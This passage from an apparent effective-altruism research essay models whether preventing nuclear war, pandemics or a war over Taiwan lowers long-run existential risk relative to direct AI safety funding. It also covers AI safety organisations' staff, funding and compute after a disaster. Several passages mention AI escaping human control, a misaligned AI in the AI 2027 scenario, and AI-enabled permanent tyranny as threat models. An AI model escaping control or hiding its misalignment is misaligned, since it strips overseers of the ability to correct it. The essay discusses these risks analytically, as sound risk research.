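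### Beckstead's case for a dual focus

The obstacles discussed so far are physical, and none looks insurmountable. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the early Open Philanthropy post on disasters with survivors, was more worried about whether science and tolerant societies would come back. He accepted that the very long-term future matters more than anything else, and still argued for a "dual focus" on extinction and on catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions.

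One argument starts from the claim that, outside AI, disasters with survivors are much more likely than extinction. If a pandemic that kills a billion people is 50 times as likely as one that kills everyone, the two pose equal risks to the long-run future when civilisation has a 2% chance of never recovering from the smaller one.

One reason to think u might be that high is that scientific and social progress over the past few centuries has no parallel in history, and historians disagree about what caused it. Beckstead asked several of them. David Christian thought that something like industrialisation was bound to happen once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations, and noted that four regions of the world with little contact had developed along similar lines. Joel Mokyr thought that it depended on a peculiar scientific culture in Europe, without which nobody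 would have invented antibiotics or computers. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe might permanently destroy the culture that made this progress possible.

Past disasters give little reason for confidence that civilisation would recover. The only one on Beckstead's list that killed more than about 5% of the world's population is the Black Death, which may have killed between 17% and 45%. It struck before the rapid progress began, so it could not have interrupted it. Beckstead compares humanity to someone tending a sapling without knowing how saplings work, who could hardly be confident that cutting off 40% of its branches would leave its eventual growth unaffected.

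He also describes how the damage might last. Innovative science depends on experienced researchers, students who learn from them in person and institutions that fund both, and much of this is concentrated in a few places. A war that hit those places could stall science for decades or end it. A second disaster might strike during the stall, and it could be man-made, because people can keep using and spreading dangerous technology after they stop inventing it. They might burn the remaining fossil fuel before finding a replacement. An authoritarian state might take power and suppress research, or countries might return to frequent war with better weapons. Even during a mostly peaceful period for the great powers, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers on secret biological weapons.

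Catastrophes could also teach people to be careful. Beckstead doubts that the lesson would extend far to other kinds of risk, since the 1918 influenza helped motivate work on pandemics but not on nuclear weapons. Overall, he guesses that recovery is "significantly more likely than not", which is consistent with a u of 10% or even 20%.

Beckstead and Rodriguez disagree mainly about culture. Rodriguez's factor of 5 to 10 assumes that useful institutions and values would outlast the disaster, as religions and legal traditions have outlasted empires. Beckstead thinks nobody understands those institutions well enough to count on that. The historical record doesn't settle the matter, but his claim about how little is known is better supported than his view of what would happen. Not knowing what causes progress justifies a wide range for u but doesn't by itself make a high value likely. Universities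 in large parts of the world would probably survive most of the wars and pandemics he has in mind.

### Whether democracy and good values would return

A recovered civilisation might have modern technology and a much worse government. MacAskill expects a culture that emerged from a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded. He also thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again, so starting over would probably make things worse.

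There are reasons to doubt this. Democracies might survive a nuclear winter better than other states, in which case survivors would not have to reinvent democracy. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, used an AI model to list 74 historical civilisations and found about four apparently independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in Mexico. This is weak evidence, as the writer acknowledges, because the count depends on how one defines "democratic" and "independent". Still, if dozens of separate societies emerged after a collapse, some would probably have elected or consultative government.

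Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, leaves open whether liberal democracies would withstand a major nuclear war better or worse than autocracies, a question nobody has a good way to answer.

The comparison with AI work depends heavily on when bad government would do permanent damage. Rodriguez points out that controlling every group of survivors would take advanced weapons and surveillance, which wouldn't be available after a collapse. An ordinary dictatorship eventually falls, and other countries may be freer anyway. A tyranny is therefore most likely to become permanent once its rulers have advanced AI, and that harm belongs in r_C. Beckstead's range of bad outcomes includes some of these cases, so a funder who included the whole range in u and then raised r_C for the same reason would count them twice.

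### When civilisation collapses more than once

A civilisation that regains nuclear weapons after a catastrophe can use them again, so a single probability of recovery leaves out what happens after rebuilding. Three models posted on the Effective Altruism Forum follow civilisation through a series of states: a scramble for survival, pre-industrial life, industry, a "time of perils" in which weapons can return civilisation to an earlier state, settlements on several planets, and finally settlements around several stars. Extinction is possible along the way. Each model is a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

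In the simplest version, the odds of success are the same after every collapse. In the second, they get worse each time as people use up coal and phosphorus. The third follows the time of perils year by year, so it also includes smaller setbacks. In one example, the yearly chance of collapse is 0.2%, so a depression that sets progress back ten years adds about two percentage points to the chance of collapse. If a collapse then cuts the odds of success by a fifth, the depression reduces the future's expected value by about 0.4%.

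The same idea changes u. Suppose each attempt to rebuild fails with probability f, and each civilisation that does rebuild has a probability m of collapsing again before it reaches advanced AI. Then

u = f/(1 − (1−f)·m)

With f at 3% and m at 50%, u is 5.8%, nearly double the chance that a single attempt fails. If the second attempt instead fails 30% of the time because the easily mined coal is gone, u is more than 17%. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or a few but is much less sure about many, so her estimate for a single recovery could be right and u could still be much higher. Nobody knows how often a rebuilt civilisation would fall again, so m = 50% is only an illustration.

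If resources limit how many times civilisation can rebuild, resilience projects that save coal for later civilisations could be worth more than those that help the next one rebuild quickly. A war that destroys materials would also do more lasting harm than a pandemic that leaves them intact.

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* turns the models into calculators that let readers enter their own probabilities and see how a catastrophe changes the chance of a secure interstellar future. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* states the underlying principle that the harm of a catastrophe is the total change it makes to the probability of eventual flourishing, of which recovery is only part. In the terms used here, that change combines u with the difference between r_C and r_N.

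The calculators can't yet show whether work on AI or on other catastrophes should get more money. When a commenter on *Fruit-picking* asked for an explicit model of that question, the author agreed that one was needed and said the earlier model was too simple to capture it. A better model would have to include the yearly risk from each source, the difficulty of flourishing after recovery, and whether safe AI would also protect people from other weapons.

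### The dispute over nuclear war

Vasco Grilo estimated the near-term annual probability of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10^-12, or about 1 in 170 billion. He concluded that donors concerned with extinction should prefer work on AI.

Grilo's estimate depends heavily on the chance of human extinction if food production falls below what people need. Grilo puts this at one in a million, on the grounds that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A commenter objected that this lifespan reflects ordinary conditions, while the calculation should use a species' chances during a famine. Grilo replied that humans normally have large advantages over other mammals, and that a famine would only reduce them to the position of a typical species.

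A harder objection to answer is that the model might be wrong, and a risk estimate has to account for that possibility. If there is a 10% chance that the true annual risk is 1 in 100,000, the expected risk is at least 1 in a million whatever the model's result, about 170,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo answered that he had considered many models and allowed for unknown causes. But a figure this small requires extraordinary confidence that no important route to extinction is missing, and nobody knows enough about nuclear war to justify that confidence.

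Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, agreed with much of Grilo's position. He doesn't think funders should treat nuclear war as a direct extinction risk, and he favours AI for anyone focused on future generations. But he argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A full-scale war could wreck international cooperation, replace liberal governments with worse ones and lead a state to release a hidden arsenal of biological weapons. Shulman thought a war that destroyed the NATO economies and left China dominant just as advanced AI was arriving could greatly raise the chance of permanent totalitarianism.

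Grilo and Shulman are estimating different things. Grilo's number is a yearly probability of war multiplied by the chance that the war kills everyone. Founders Pledge combines several forecasts to put the annual probability of nuclear war at about 1%. Dividing Grilo's number by that probability would imply a chance of roughly six in ten billion that any given war causes extinction. This chance is only part of u because it leaves out failure to rebuild. Shulman describes the full difference between a world that has had the war and one that hasn't, u + (1−u)·r_C − r_N. A hidden arsenal that killed the survivors would raise u, while a dictator who controlled advanced AI would raise r_C.

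Grilo was not persuaded that the indirect effects are large. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to an AI-enforced tyranny this century were below 1 in 100 million, and he suspected that projects aimed directly at preventing tyranny would be more effective than projects aimed at nuclear war. He and Shulman differ less in their practical advice than in their estimates. Shulman said the amount he had favoured for nuclear work was less than 1% of what he would give to AI at the margin, because he considers the near-term risks from AI larger, likelier, more tractable and more neglected.

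### How large u could be

As Founders Pledge stresses, the harm from a nuclear war grows more than proportionally with the war's size, so u should rise steeply with severity. The ranges below are rough interpretations of the positions above. They exclude, as far as possible, the part of Beckstead's worry that belongs in r_C.

| Share of humanity killed | Low value of u | High value of u | Reasons for the range |
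|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50%, most infrastructure intact | 0.1% | 10% | Industry probably continues somewhere, but Beckstead doubts that progress would |
| About 90%, with ruined infrastructure and a colder climate | 1% | 20% | Rodriguez's best-guess rebuilding times, with the low and the cautious extinction rates |
| 99.9–99.99% | 3% | 70% | MacAskill's optimism, against Rodriguez's pessimistic rebuilding times and cautious extinction rate |
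| 99.999% or more | 50% | Near 100% | Rodriguez's tipping point for direct extinction |

Most global catastrophes would fall in the first row. If 90% do, 9% fall in the second and 1% in the third, average u is about 0.2% with the low values and 11.5% with the high ones. Nearly four-fifths of the high figure comes from the first row, where billions survive and nobody has to reinvent farming. The value of u therefore depends more on whether Beckstead is right that science and open societies might fail to recover from a disaster that leaves billions alive than on whether a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation.

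The value of the food plans depends heavily on where u falls in this range. With c at 10% and r_C at 15%, as in the earlier example, halving u lowers long-run risk by about 0.01 percentage points if u starts at 0.2%, and by about 0.5 percentage points if it starts at 11.5%.

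## How a catastrophe would change the danger from advanced AI

Preventing a catastrophe does more for the long-run future if r_C, the risk from advanced AI after recovery, is higher than r_N, the risk if no catastrophe comes first. Whether r_C is higher probably depends on how long the catastrophe delays advanced AI. A war that cuts the supply of advanced chips, or a severe pandemic, might delay it by a few years. Much the same governments and companies would then resume the work, with their existing disputes and some new ones. A collapse could delay it by generations, and the people who eventually built advanced AI might have little in common with today's developers.

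A war over Taiwan that stayed conventional might kill too few people to count as a global catastrophe on the stricter definition. It could still greatly change the danger from AI, so a funder might give it a separate branch in the tree, with u close to zero.

### When delay lowers the total risk

The most obvious reason for r_C to be lower is that a delay gives people more time to make AI safe. But humanity also has to survive the extra years without a safe superintelligence, which could protect it from asteroids, wars and engineered plagues. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delay tends to lower total risk when AI risk is high compared with the other risks, and to raise it when AI risk is comparatively low.

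Suppose AI risk is 10% and a delay adds three percentage points of existential risk from other sources. Humanity then has a 97% chance of reaching advanced AI with its future intact. To keep the overall chance of a good outcome at 90%, the chance of getting through the arrival of AI must rise to 0.90/0.97, or about 92.8%. The delay therefore breaks even if AI risk falls from 10% to about 7.2%. The calculation is the same as for the break-even value of r_C, with the added risk in place of u.

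| AI risk without delay | Break-even AI risk if delay adds 1 point | If it adds 3 points | If it adds 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.1% | Impossible |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45.7% |

Research can't remove more AI risk than there is, so someone who puts AI risk at 5% should reject any delay that adds eight percentage points of other risk. Someone who puts it at 50% needs only a small improvement in safety to justify the same delay.

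The paper estimates the other risks from Toby Ord's figures. Asteroids, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 percentage points a year, so 1,000 years of waiting would add about three points. New technologies are more dangerous. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, other human-made risks and unforeseen risks combine to about 8% over a century, close to his 10% for AI. If that danger is spread evenly, a delay of roughly 35 years would add three points. At the paper's guess of one point of AI risk removed per year, researchers would offset that in under three years. If they removed only 0.05 points a year, the 35-year delay would do more harm than good.

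Some writers think waiting is much more dangerous than this. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human institutions make too many mistakes to be trusted with nuclear weapons indefinitely. That is a good reason to worry about nuclear war, but it doesn't bring the yearly existential risk close to one percentage point. Founders Pledge estimates the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, so nearly every such war would have to ruin humanity's future permanently for the risk to cancel the benefit of a year of research at the paper's rate.

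The larger problem is that this rate assumes a working research field. The paper also predicts that alignment research will become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the final one. A century without working data centres might therefore contribute less to safety than two years of research on powerful models. The added risk would probably be higher too, because survivors of a collapse might regain the ability to engineer pathogens long before they could make advanced chips, and would then face that danger for decades without help from AI.

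### A war over Taiwan

A war could delay advanced AI by years, most plausibly by disrupting the supply of chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most powerful AI chips at its factories in Taiwan. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) note that TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona but still has to send them to Taiwan for packaging, a late manufacturing step. They doubt that the United States will gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

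AI hardware still depended on Taiwan in September 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's newest AI platform, Vera Rubin, relied on 150 suppliers there, and doubts that American factories will be ready before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its filing warned that a conflict or blockade could "severely disrupt the global supply of advanced chips", as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. The effects could last for years, according to UDN's *Anthropic IPO說明書曝光 點出晶片在台生產風險大*. Companies try to list every danger in such filings, and this one devotes more than 90 pages to them, so the warning is not evidence that a war is likely. But Anthropic buys these chips, so it has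 good reason to know how hard they would be to replace.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 15-year forecast dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona factory opened, and is probably too pessimistic now.

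If a war delayed advanced AI by 20 months, and safety research continued throughout and lowered AI risk by one percentage point a year, a 10% risk would fall to about 8.3%. But if the war also made advanced AI just a fifth more dangerous to build, the risk would return to 10%.

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can stop to fix a safety problem, but a war that cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan might remove that lead. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* applies this to *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the leading American company discovers that its AI is misaligned. The commenter argues that if a war had left China with about as much computing power as the United States, neither side could have slowed down without falling behind. War might also lead governments to merge their AI companies into national projects. That would leave fewer developers, but two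 projects run by countries at war could be more reckless than ten companies under one government.

It isn't clear that the war would close the gap, however. China also depends on Taiwan for many of its chips, and the essay on war timelines notes that the United States would still have the Arizona factory and Intel's. The United States would almost certainly also stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The balance would then depend on which country could expand its own production faster. The essay is explicitly uncertain about this and calls for proper modeling. A settlement could also change the balance if Washington traded access to chip technology for peace.

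If leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive during the war, the essay predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret national projects and assassinations, with little room for safety research or any agreement on AI. It acknowledges that the two countries might sabotage each other so thoroughly that advanced AI came much later. The extra time would still be hard to use well, because few governments would let their researchers publish safety results that an enemy could use, and outside inspectors would have trouble getting into secret laboratories.

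Progress might also suddenly speed up again. Data centres outside the war zone would keep running, and developers could go on improving their methods with the chips they had. Once many new chips arrived, those better methods could produce a jump in ability before safety researchers had any models of similar power to study.

The race for AI could help cause a war over Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead, they might attack Taiwan partly to cut off the supply of chips while the United States still depended on them. They stress that China's motives regarding Taiwan are mainly political, and that its leaders may not believe advanced AI is close. The Council on Foreign Relations article casts more doubt on whether chips matter to Beijing. Chinese regulators are considering a ban on domestic companies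 using foreign chip factories, which would make little sense if China hoped to seize TSMC's. This is good evidence against a war to capture the factories, but China might still fight to deny them to the United States, and it would lose less by destroying the supply if it no longer needed Taiwanese chips.

If AI rivalry makes war more likely, diplomacy that calms the rivalry lowers both c and r_N. A funder who classed such diplomacy only as AI work would then underestimate its value.

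Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to the essay on war timelines. Its author thought the 22% figure was a little high. The estimates exclude blockades, which could also stop chip exports, and most of the wars they cover would presumably fall far short of a nuclear exchange.

A severe pandemic would leave chips and data centres intact but kill or disable some of the people who run them. Countries might cooperate against it, but they might also blame one another for it, especially if the pathogen had come from a laboratory. Employers short of workers would have strong reason to automate, which could draw more money into AI and shorten the delay to AI development. A pandemic therefore gives less reason than a war to expect r_C to rise, but also little reason to expect a long, useful pause.

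### Hostility and the chance of compromise

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, argued more broadly that catastrophes make advanced AI more dangerous. He judges a catastrophe by its effect on compromise, the ability of countries and groups with different values to agree on how to build advanced AI instead of racing for control of it. He guesses that a race could make the future 10% to 1,000% worse than a slow, cautious approach would.

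Tomasik's main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, in a project of more than 130,000 people. India's programme grew out of conflict with China, Pakistan's out of conflict with India, and Israel's out of wars with its neighbours. In each case, conflict made a government willing to spend heavily and take risks to get a dangerous technology. Tomasik thinks almost any large disaster makes war more likely, so the argument extends to pandemics and financial collapse. Like MacAskill, he suspects that starting over would make the world worse.

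The analogy with atomic bombs is imperfect because only governments had much reason to build them, whereas AI is commercially valuable and companies already race to build it in peacetime. Much of the haste that Tomasik feared from war is therefore already part of r_N. War would still add secrecy and hatred between governments, but the difference between r_C and r_N may be smaller than his examples suggest.

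Tomasik also grants that catastrophes might have some good effects:

- People who have been through hardship may care more about preventing suffering.
- Slower technological progress might leave more time to think about risks, although a richer and faster-moving society can also afford more people to think about them.
- A rebuilt society with less oil might be less prone to dictatorship, if the disputed theory of a "resource curse" is right.
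- A shared danger might bring rivals together, as it did in a 1954 experiment in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp had to cooperate on problems that affected both.

The founding of the United Nations after the Second World War is an example of the last of these. But the First World War helped cause the Second, and Tomasik finds it more common for one conflict to lead to another than for people to learn from it how to avoid the next.

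Even survivors who had become more cautious might not act on their caution. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who must decide when to deploy advanced AI. The winner takes nearly everything, but a disaster would hurt both equally. A simplified version shows how the trap works. Suppose that deploying first is worth 100 if it goes well, that it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 1,000, and that the loser of the race gets nothing. Then

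value of deploying first = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

value of waiting while the rival deploys = −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Both sides would be better off if neither deployed, which is worth 0. But a side that expects its rival to deploy does better by deploying first. The harm from the disaster is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. Doubling it to 2,000 changes the values to −320 and −400, and deploying first is still better by 80. This is why Tan expects that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters short of the worst, would not stop the race. People would presumably learn even less about AI from a war or pandemic that had nothing to do with it.

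The result depends on each side expecting the other to deploy. If each instead trusts the other to hold back, deploying scores −120 and holding back scores 0, so both hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found a similar stable outcome in a 2025 model that Tan discusses, for cases where the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain rivals who trust or can check on each other, but it does little to restrain other rivals.

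A recent war between the two leading AI powers would destroy much of that trust. It would also make it harder to hold developers liable for the harm they cause or to share the winner's prize, as Tan proposes, because both remedies need courts or treaties that the rivals respect. I think this is the strongest reason to expect r_C to exceed r_N after a delay of only a few years.

Tomasik does not extend his argument to shelters and other measures that help people recover. They come too late to prevent the disorder that makes compromise harder, and they might make governments less careful about avoiding the catastrophe. His other reason is that he gives most weight to preventing suffering, and survivors who recovered might spread suffering through space. In a note added in 2015, he withdrew his support even for preventing non-AI existential risks, partly because an engineered pathogen might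 cause extinction rather than chaos.

Someone who wants humanity to have a long future will reject that last reason, since for them survival is the purpose of the food plans, but they should accept the first. Food plans that only help after order has broken down don't help keep r_C low, but plans that stop a famine from toppling governments might. Tomasik makes a possible exception for measures that keep society stable through a lesser disaster.

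### After a collapse

If engineered diseases brought down civilisation this decade but left survivors, the collapse might avert a disaster with AI, delay it by a century or so, or put humanity on a course towards worse values. *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?* raises the question of which would happen but doesn't answer it, and nobody else seems to have a good answer either.

Some of the dangers of a short delay would fade if the delay lasted generations. The United States and China might no longer be hostile to each other, or might no longer exist. If industry recovered in one region well before the rest, its government could build advanced AI without a close rival and take decades to do it. People who had grown up among ruins might be wary of powerful technology.

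But the caution would have to last until a rebuilt society could make advanced chips, and by then the collapse might be as remote as the Black Death is now. About 80 years passed between the first electronic computers and today's AI models, and much of that time was spent finding methods that worked. The survivors' descendants could look those methods up in any AI papers that survived. They might then go from their first good chips to advanced AI in a fraction of the time, which would leave them fewer years to study weaker systems along the way.

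Competition could return as well. Tomasik suspects that technology is more certain to come back than democracy, because conflict forces states to improve their weapons but not to consult their citizens. One objection is that people who can't cooperate will never build an advanced civilisation, so any that emerges must be fairly peaceful. He answers that a rebuilding society might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty to its own group and indifference to outsiders.

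Either would matter a great deal once that society had advanced AI, which could let a cruel government keep power permanently. Technical safety research does not help with this, and might make it worse by giving the government more dependable AI. If democratic values did not recover, r_C could therefore be high even in a society that took great care to keep AI under control.

These effects could easily cancel. Suppose that r_N is 10%, with seven points from AI that escapes human control and three from people who use AI to impose a permanent tyranny. If a collapse halved the first risk and doubled the second, r_C would be 9.5%. If the original split were six and four, the same changes would make r_C 11%. In this example, a one-point difference in the split determines whether the collapse raises or lowers the risk from AI, and nobody knows the split that precisely.

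How much r_C changes the value of prevention also depends on u. If u is 5%, as in the earlier example, lowering c by one point reduces long-run risk by about 0.04 points when r_C is 9.5% and by about 0.05 points when it is 11%. If u is 0.2%, the low average from the previous section, the same reduction raises long-run risk by about 0.003 points when r_C is 9.5% and lowers it by about 0.012 points when r_C is 11%. For a true collapse, u is probably well above 0.2%, so a slightly lower r_C would not make prevention harmful. For a chip war, u is close to zero, so whether prevention lowers long-run risk depends almost entirely on whether hostility adds more to the danger from AI than the extra time removes. I would guess that it does, but a model of how the war would affect each country's chip supply could change my answer.

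### Why a lower AI risk is no reason to welcome a catastrophe

Even if a funder concluded that a catastrophe would make advanced AI safer, it would be wrong to hope for one, or to let one happen when it could be prevented cheaply. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths, which would matter whatever happened to the long-run future.

The calculations above show that there is no reliable estimate of how much a catastrophe would lower existential risk. A one-point shift in a number that nobody has measured can change whether the risk falls or rises. Without a reliable estimate, a person who cared only about the long-run future could not support the argument they might make, that even a small fall in existential risk outweighs 800 million deaths. A funder who wrongly decided against prevention also could not undo the mistake, whereas one who supported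 prevention and was wrong about r_C would still have saved a great many lives.

Tomasik reaches the same practical conclusion from his own values. Even if catastrophes improved the prospects for compromise, he says, people should never support them, because so many others care deeply about preventing them. He recommends looking for improvements to the future that everyone can accept. Tolerating a catastrophe would also be a strange way to seek cooperation on AI, because it would mean accepting the deaths of the people one hopes to cooperate with.

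There are much better ways to gain time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* favours differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. Governments could slow AI and risky biotechnology together, so that the extra years did not expose humanity to new pandemics. Providers of large amounts of computing power could refuse customers who showed no commitment to safety. A deliberate 20-month pause would give researchers as much time as a chip war would on the shorter estimate, and they would still have working computers and contact with colleagues abroad.

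Peaceful delay also carries risks. If chips kept getting cheaper while the leading laboratories waited, more organisations could eventually afford to build a superintelligence, including some too small to have a safety team. The paper therefore suggests slowing hardware progress too, but notes that this would be difficult because chipmakers have strong reasons to resist. Countries would also have to trust one another enough to keep an agreement to slow down, which is much easier if they have not just fought a war.

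A funder who doubts that preventing war lowers long-run risk can still put the $10 million into direct AI work, or pay for war prevention from money meant to save lives now.

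## What recovery would leave AI safety organisations to work with

Extra years before advanced AI arrives help only if people use them to make it safe. After a global catastrophe, that work would fall to whatever remained of the AI safety organisations, which include institutes, nonprofits, university groups, government bodies and laboratory teams. They would need trained people, money, computing power, knowledge and some political attention.

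The losses would depend on how severe the catastrophe was. After a moderate shock, such as a war over Taiwan or a bad pandemic, most institutions would still exist and electricity would be back within months. After a collapse of the kind Rodriguez studied, survivors could not rely on having working institutions or electricity.

### People and where they live

By one count, about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author counted 400 in 2022. Readers found that the newer count omits many Chinese groups and lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where one member estimated 18. They also found that it includes some academics who mostly study other questions.

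A pandemic that killed a tenth of people at random would kill about 110 of the 1,100. Technical staff numbers have grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate the field would replace a 10% loss in about seven months and a 50% loss in under four years. Replacing experience would take longer. In 2024, senior people in the field told one interviewer that there were plenty of junior recruits but probably too few people to mentor and manage them.

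A war or an earthquake is more likely to strike some places than others, and AI work is highly concentrated. *AI Engineering* (2026), a job board's tally of its own listings, puts 48% of the AI jobs it could locate in the San Francisco Bay Area and 5.6% in London. Bay Area Metro's *Bay Area leads AI careers* reports that AI work is more than six times as common in Silicon Valley as in the United States as a whole. Brookings found a weaker concentration in the year to July 2023, when the Bay Area had nearly a quarter of American job postings in generative AI. These figures cover AI jobs in general, so they are better evidence about developers than about safety staff.

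Safety work is clustering there too. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), all 15 jobs the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November were in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, has moved its headquarters to the city and is building a campus for more than 200 people. But about 15% of the people in the 2025 count worked for three European employers (the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the Centre for the Governance of AI). An earthquake in San Francisco would probably set developers back more than safety researchers. A nuclear war could hit both, since London and Washington are also likely targets.

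The field could also recruit from outside. A survey that used an AI model to classify papers from selected 2026 conferences found 954 on safety, of which only 150 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. Most of the researchers who wrote the rest presumably work at universities and companies, and some could replace people in the field who died or lost their jobs.

None of this would help much after a collapse. MacAskill thinks a disaster killing 90–99% of people would almost certainly kill most alignment researchers and leave the rest struggling to survive. If 99% died, about 11 of the 1,100 would be left. Nobody could train new alignment researchers until there were universities and computers again, which might take generations.

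### Donations and what backs them

The 13 funders that Manifund lists gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because they rest partly on guesses and count some grants twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, though its $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks.

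Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also funds $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. An organisation with grants from both funds may therefore depend on one fortune more than is apparent from its accounts. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both as supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, along with Schmidt Sciences, whose money comes from Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

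A field that relies on one donor can lose funding even without a disaster, as happened in nuclear security. Founders Pledge reports that the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal cut philanthropic spending in the field to about $30 million a year worldwide. AI safety is becoming slightly less exposed to this risk, since Coefficient Giving reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors.

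Much of the new money will come from shares in AI companies. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Separately, UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* adds up the company's charitable fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching shares. AI safety would get only part of this money.

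The money may also be worth much less by the time anyone can spend it. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges are revocable and not legally binding, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. By the time of the listing, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had already fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A war that stopped chip exports from Taiwan would presumably hurt AI shares far more.

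TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the money for scrutinising AI just when scrutiny was most needed. That is right if an AI disaster causes the fall. If prices fall because investors doubt that AI will be profitable, developers lose money too and the danger may recede. The developers could still outlast the nonprofits that monitor them. UNN reports that Anthropic has nearly $230 billion in working capital and needs about $71 billion for its computing commitments over the next year, whereas a nonprofit whose main grant ends this spring might have to dismiss its staff within months. But Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 total about $452 billion, which is more than that capital could cover.

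Donors might also turn from AI to relief. The aid cuts of 2025 provide a mild test of this. GiveWell, which recommends health charities to donors, judged that needs had grown since the cuts. Coefficient set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, then raised this to $1 billion, about half of its giving for the year. It was also able to increase its spending on catastrophic risks that year because its total budget was growing. After a war it might have to choose between relief and catastrophic risks. The switch to relief would be easy, since several AI safety funders also support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons and already know whom to fund.

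If donors keep their fortunes, new grantmaking schemes can quickly replace those that close. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its managers transferred pending applications to Lightcone Commons, a scheme that was a month old and expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. If donors lose their fortunes, funding may take as long to recover as the stock market. After a collapse, shares and bank balances would be worth nothing, and safety work would have to wait until the economy produced more than people needed to live.

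### Computing power and access to models

Much of today's safety research involves experimenting on large models, which requires expensive chips and often a developer's permission. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, and Anthropic's commitments for the next year are about 1,400 times as large. In a chip shortage, nonprofits could not outbid companies of that size, and governments might claim the chips for defence first.

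Researchers could keep working on models that anyone can download, using the machines they already have, but they would learn less about the newest systems. Their computing power would recover along with chip production, in perhaps 20 months on the more hopeful estimate for Taiwan. Access to the newest models depends on the developers and could take longer to return, especially if a government had made the laboratories secret.

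A collapse would end these experiments, but it would also end AI development. Once people could make advanced chips again, safety researchers would need a share of them early enough to study weaker models before anyone built stronger ones.

### Political attention

Governments can lose interest in AI safety within weeks of a disaster, because the ministers and officials responsible for it also have to deal with the emergency. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have already had trouble keeping staff.

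A government at war, or short of workers after a pandemic, would probably spend more on AI for weapons and cyberdefence, or for keeping hospitals and farms running. Some of that money could pay for safety work. DARPA, the American military's research agency, already funds university work on interpreting and controlling AI with the National Science Foundation, in awards of about $1.5 million for one year. Armies need AI that follows orders, but they have less reason to pay for safeguards against a government that gives it bad orders.

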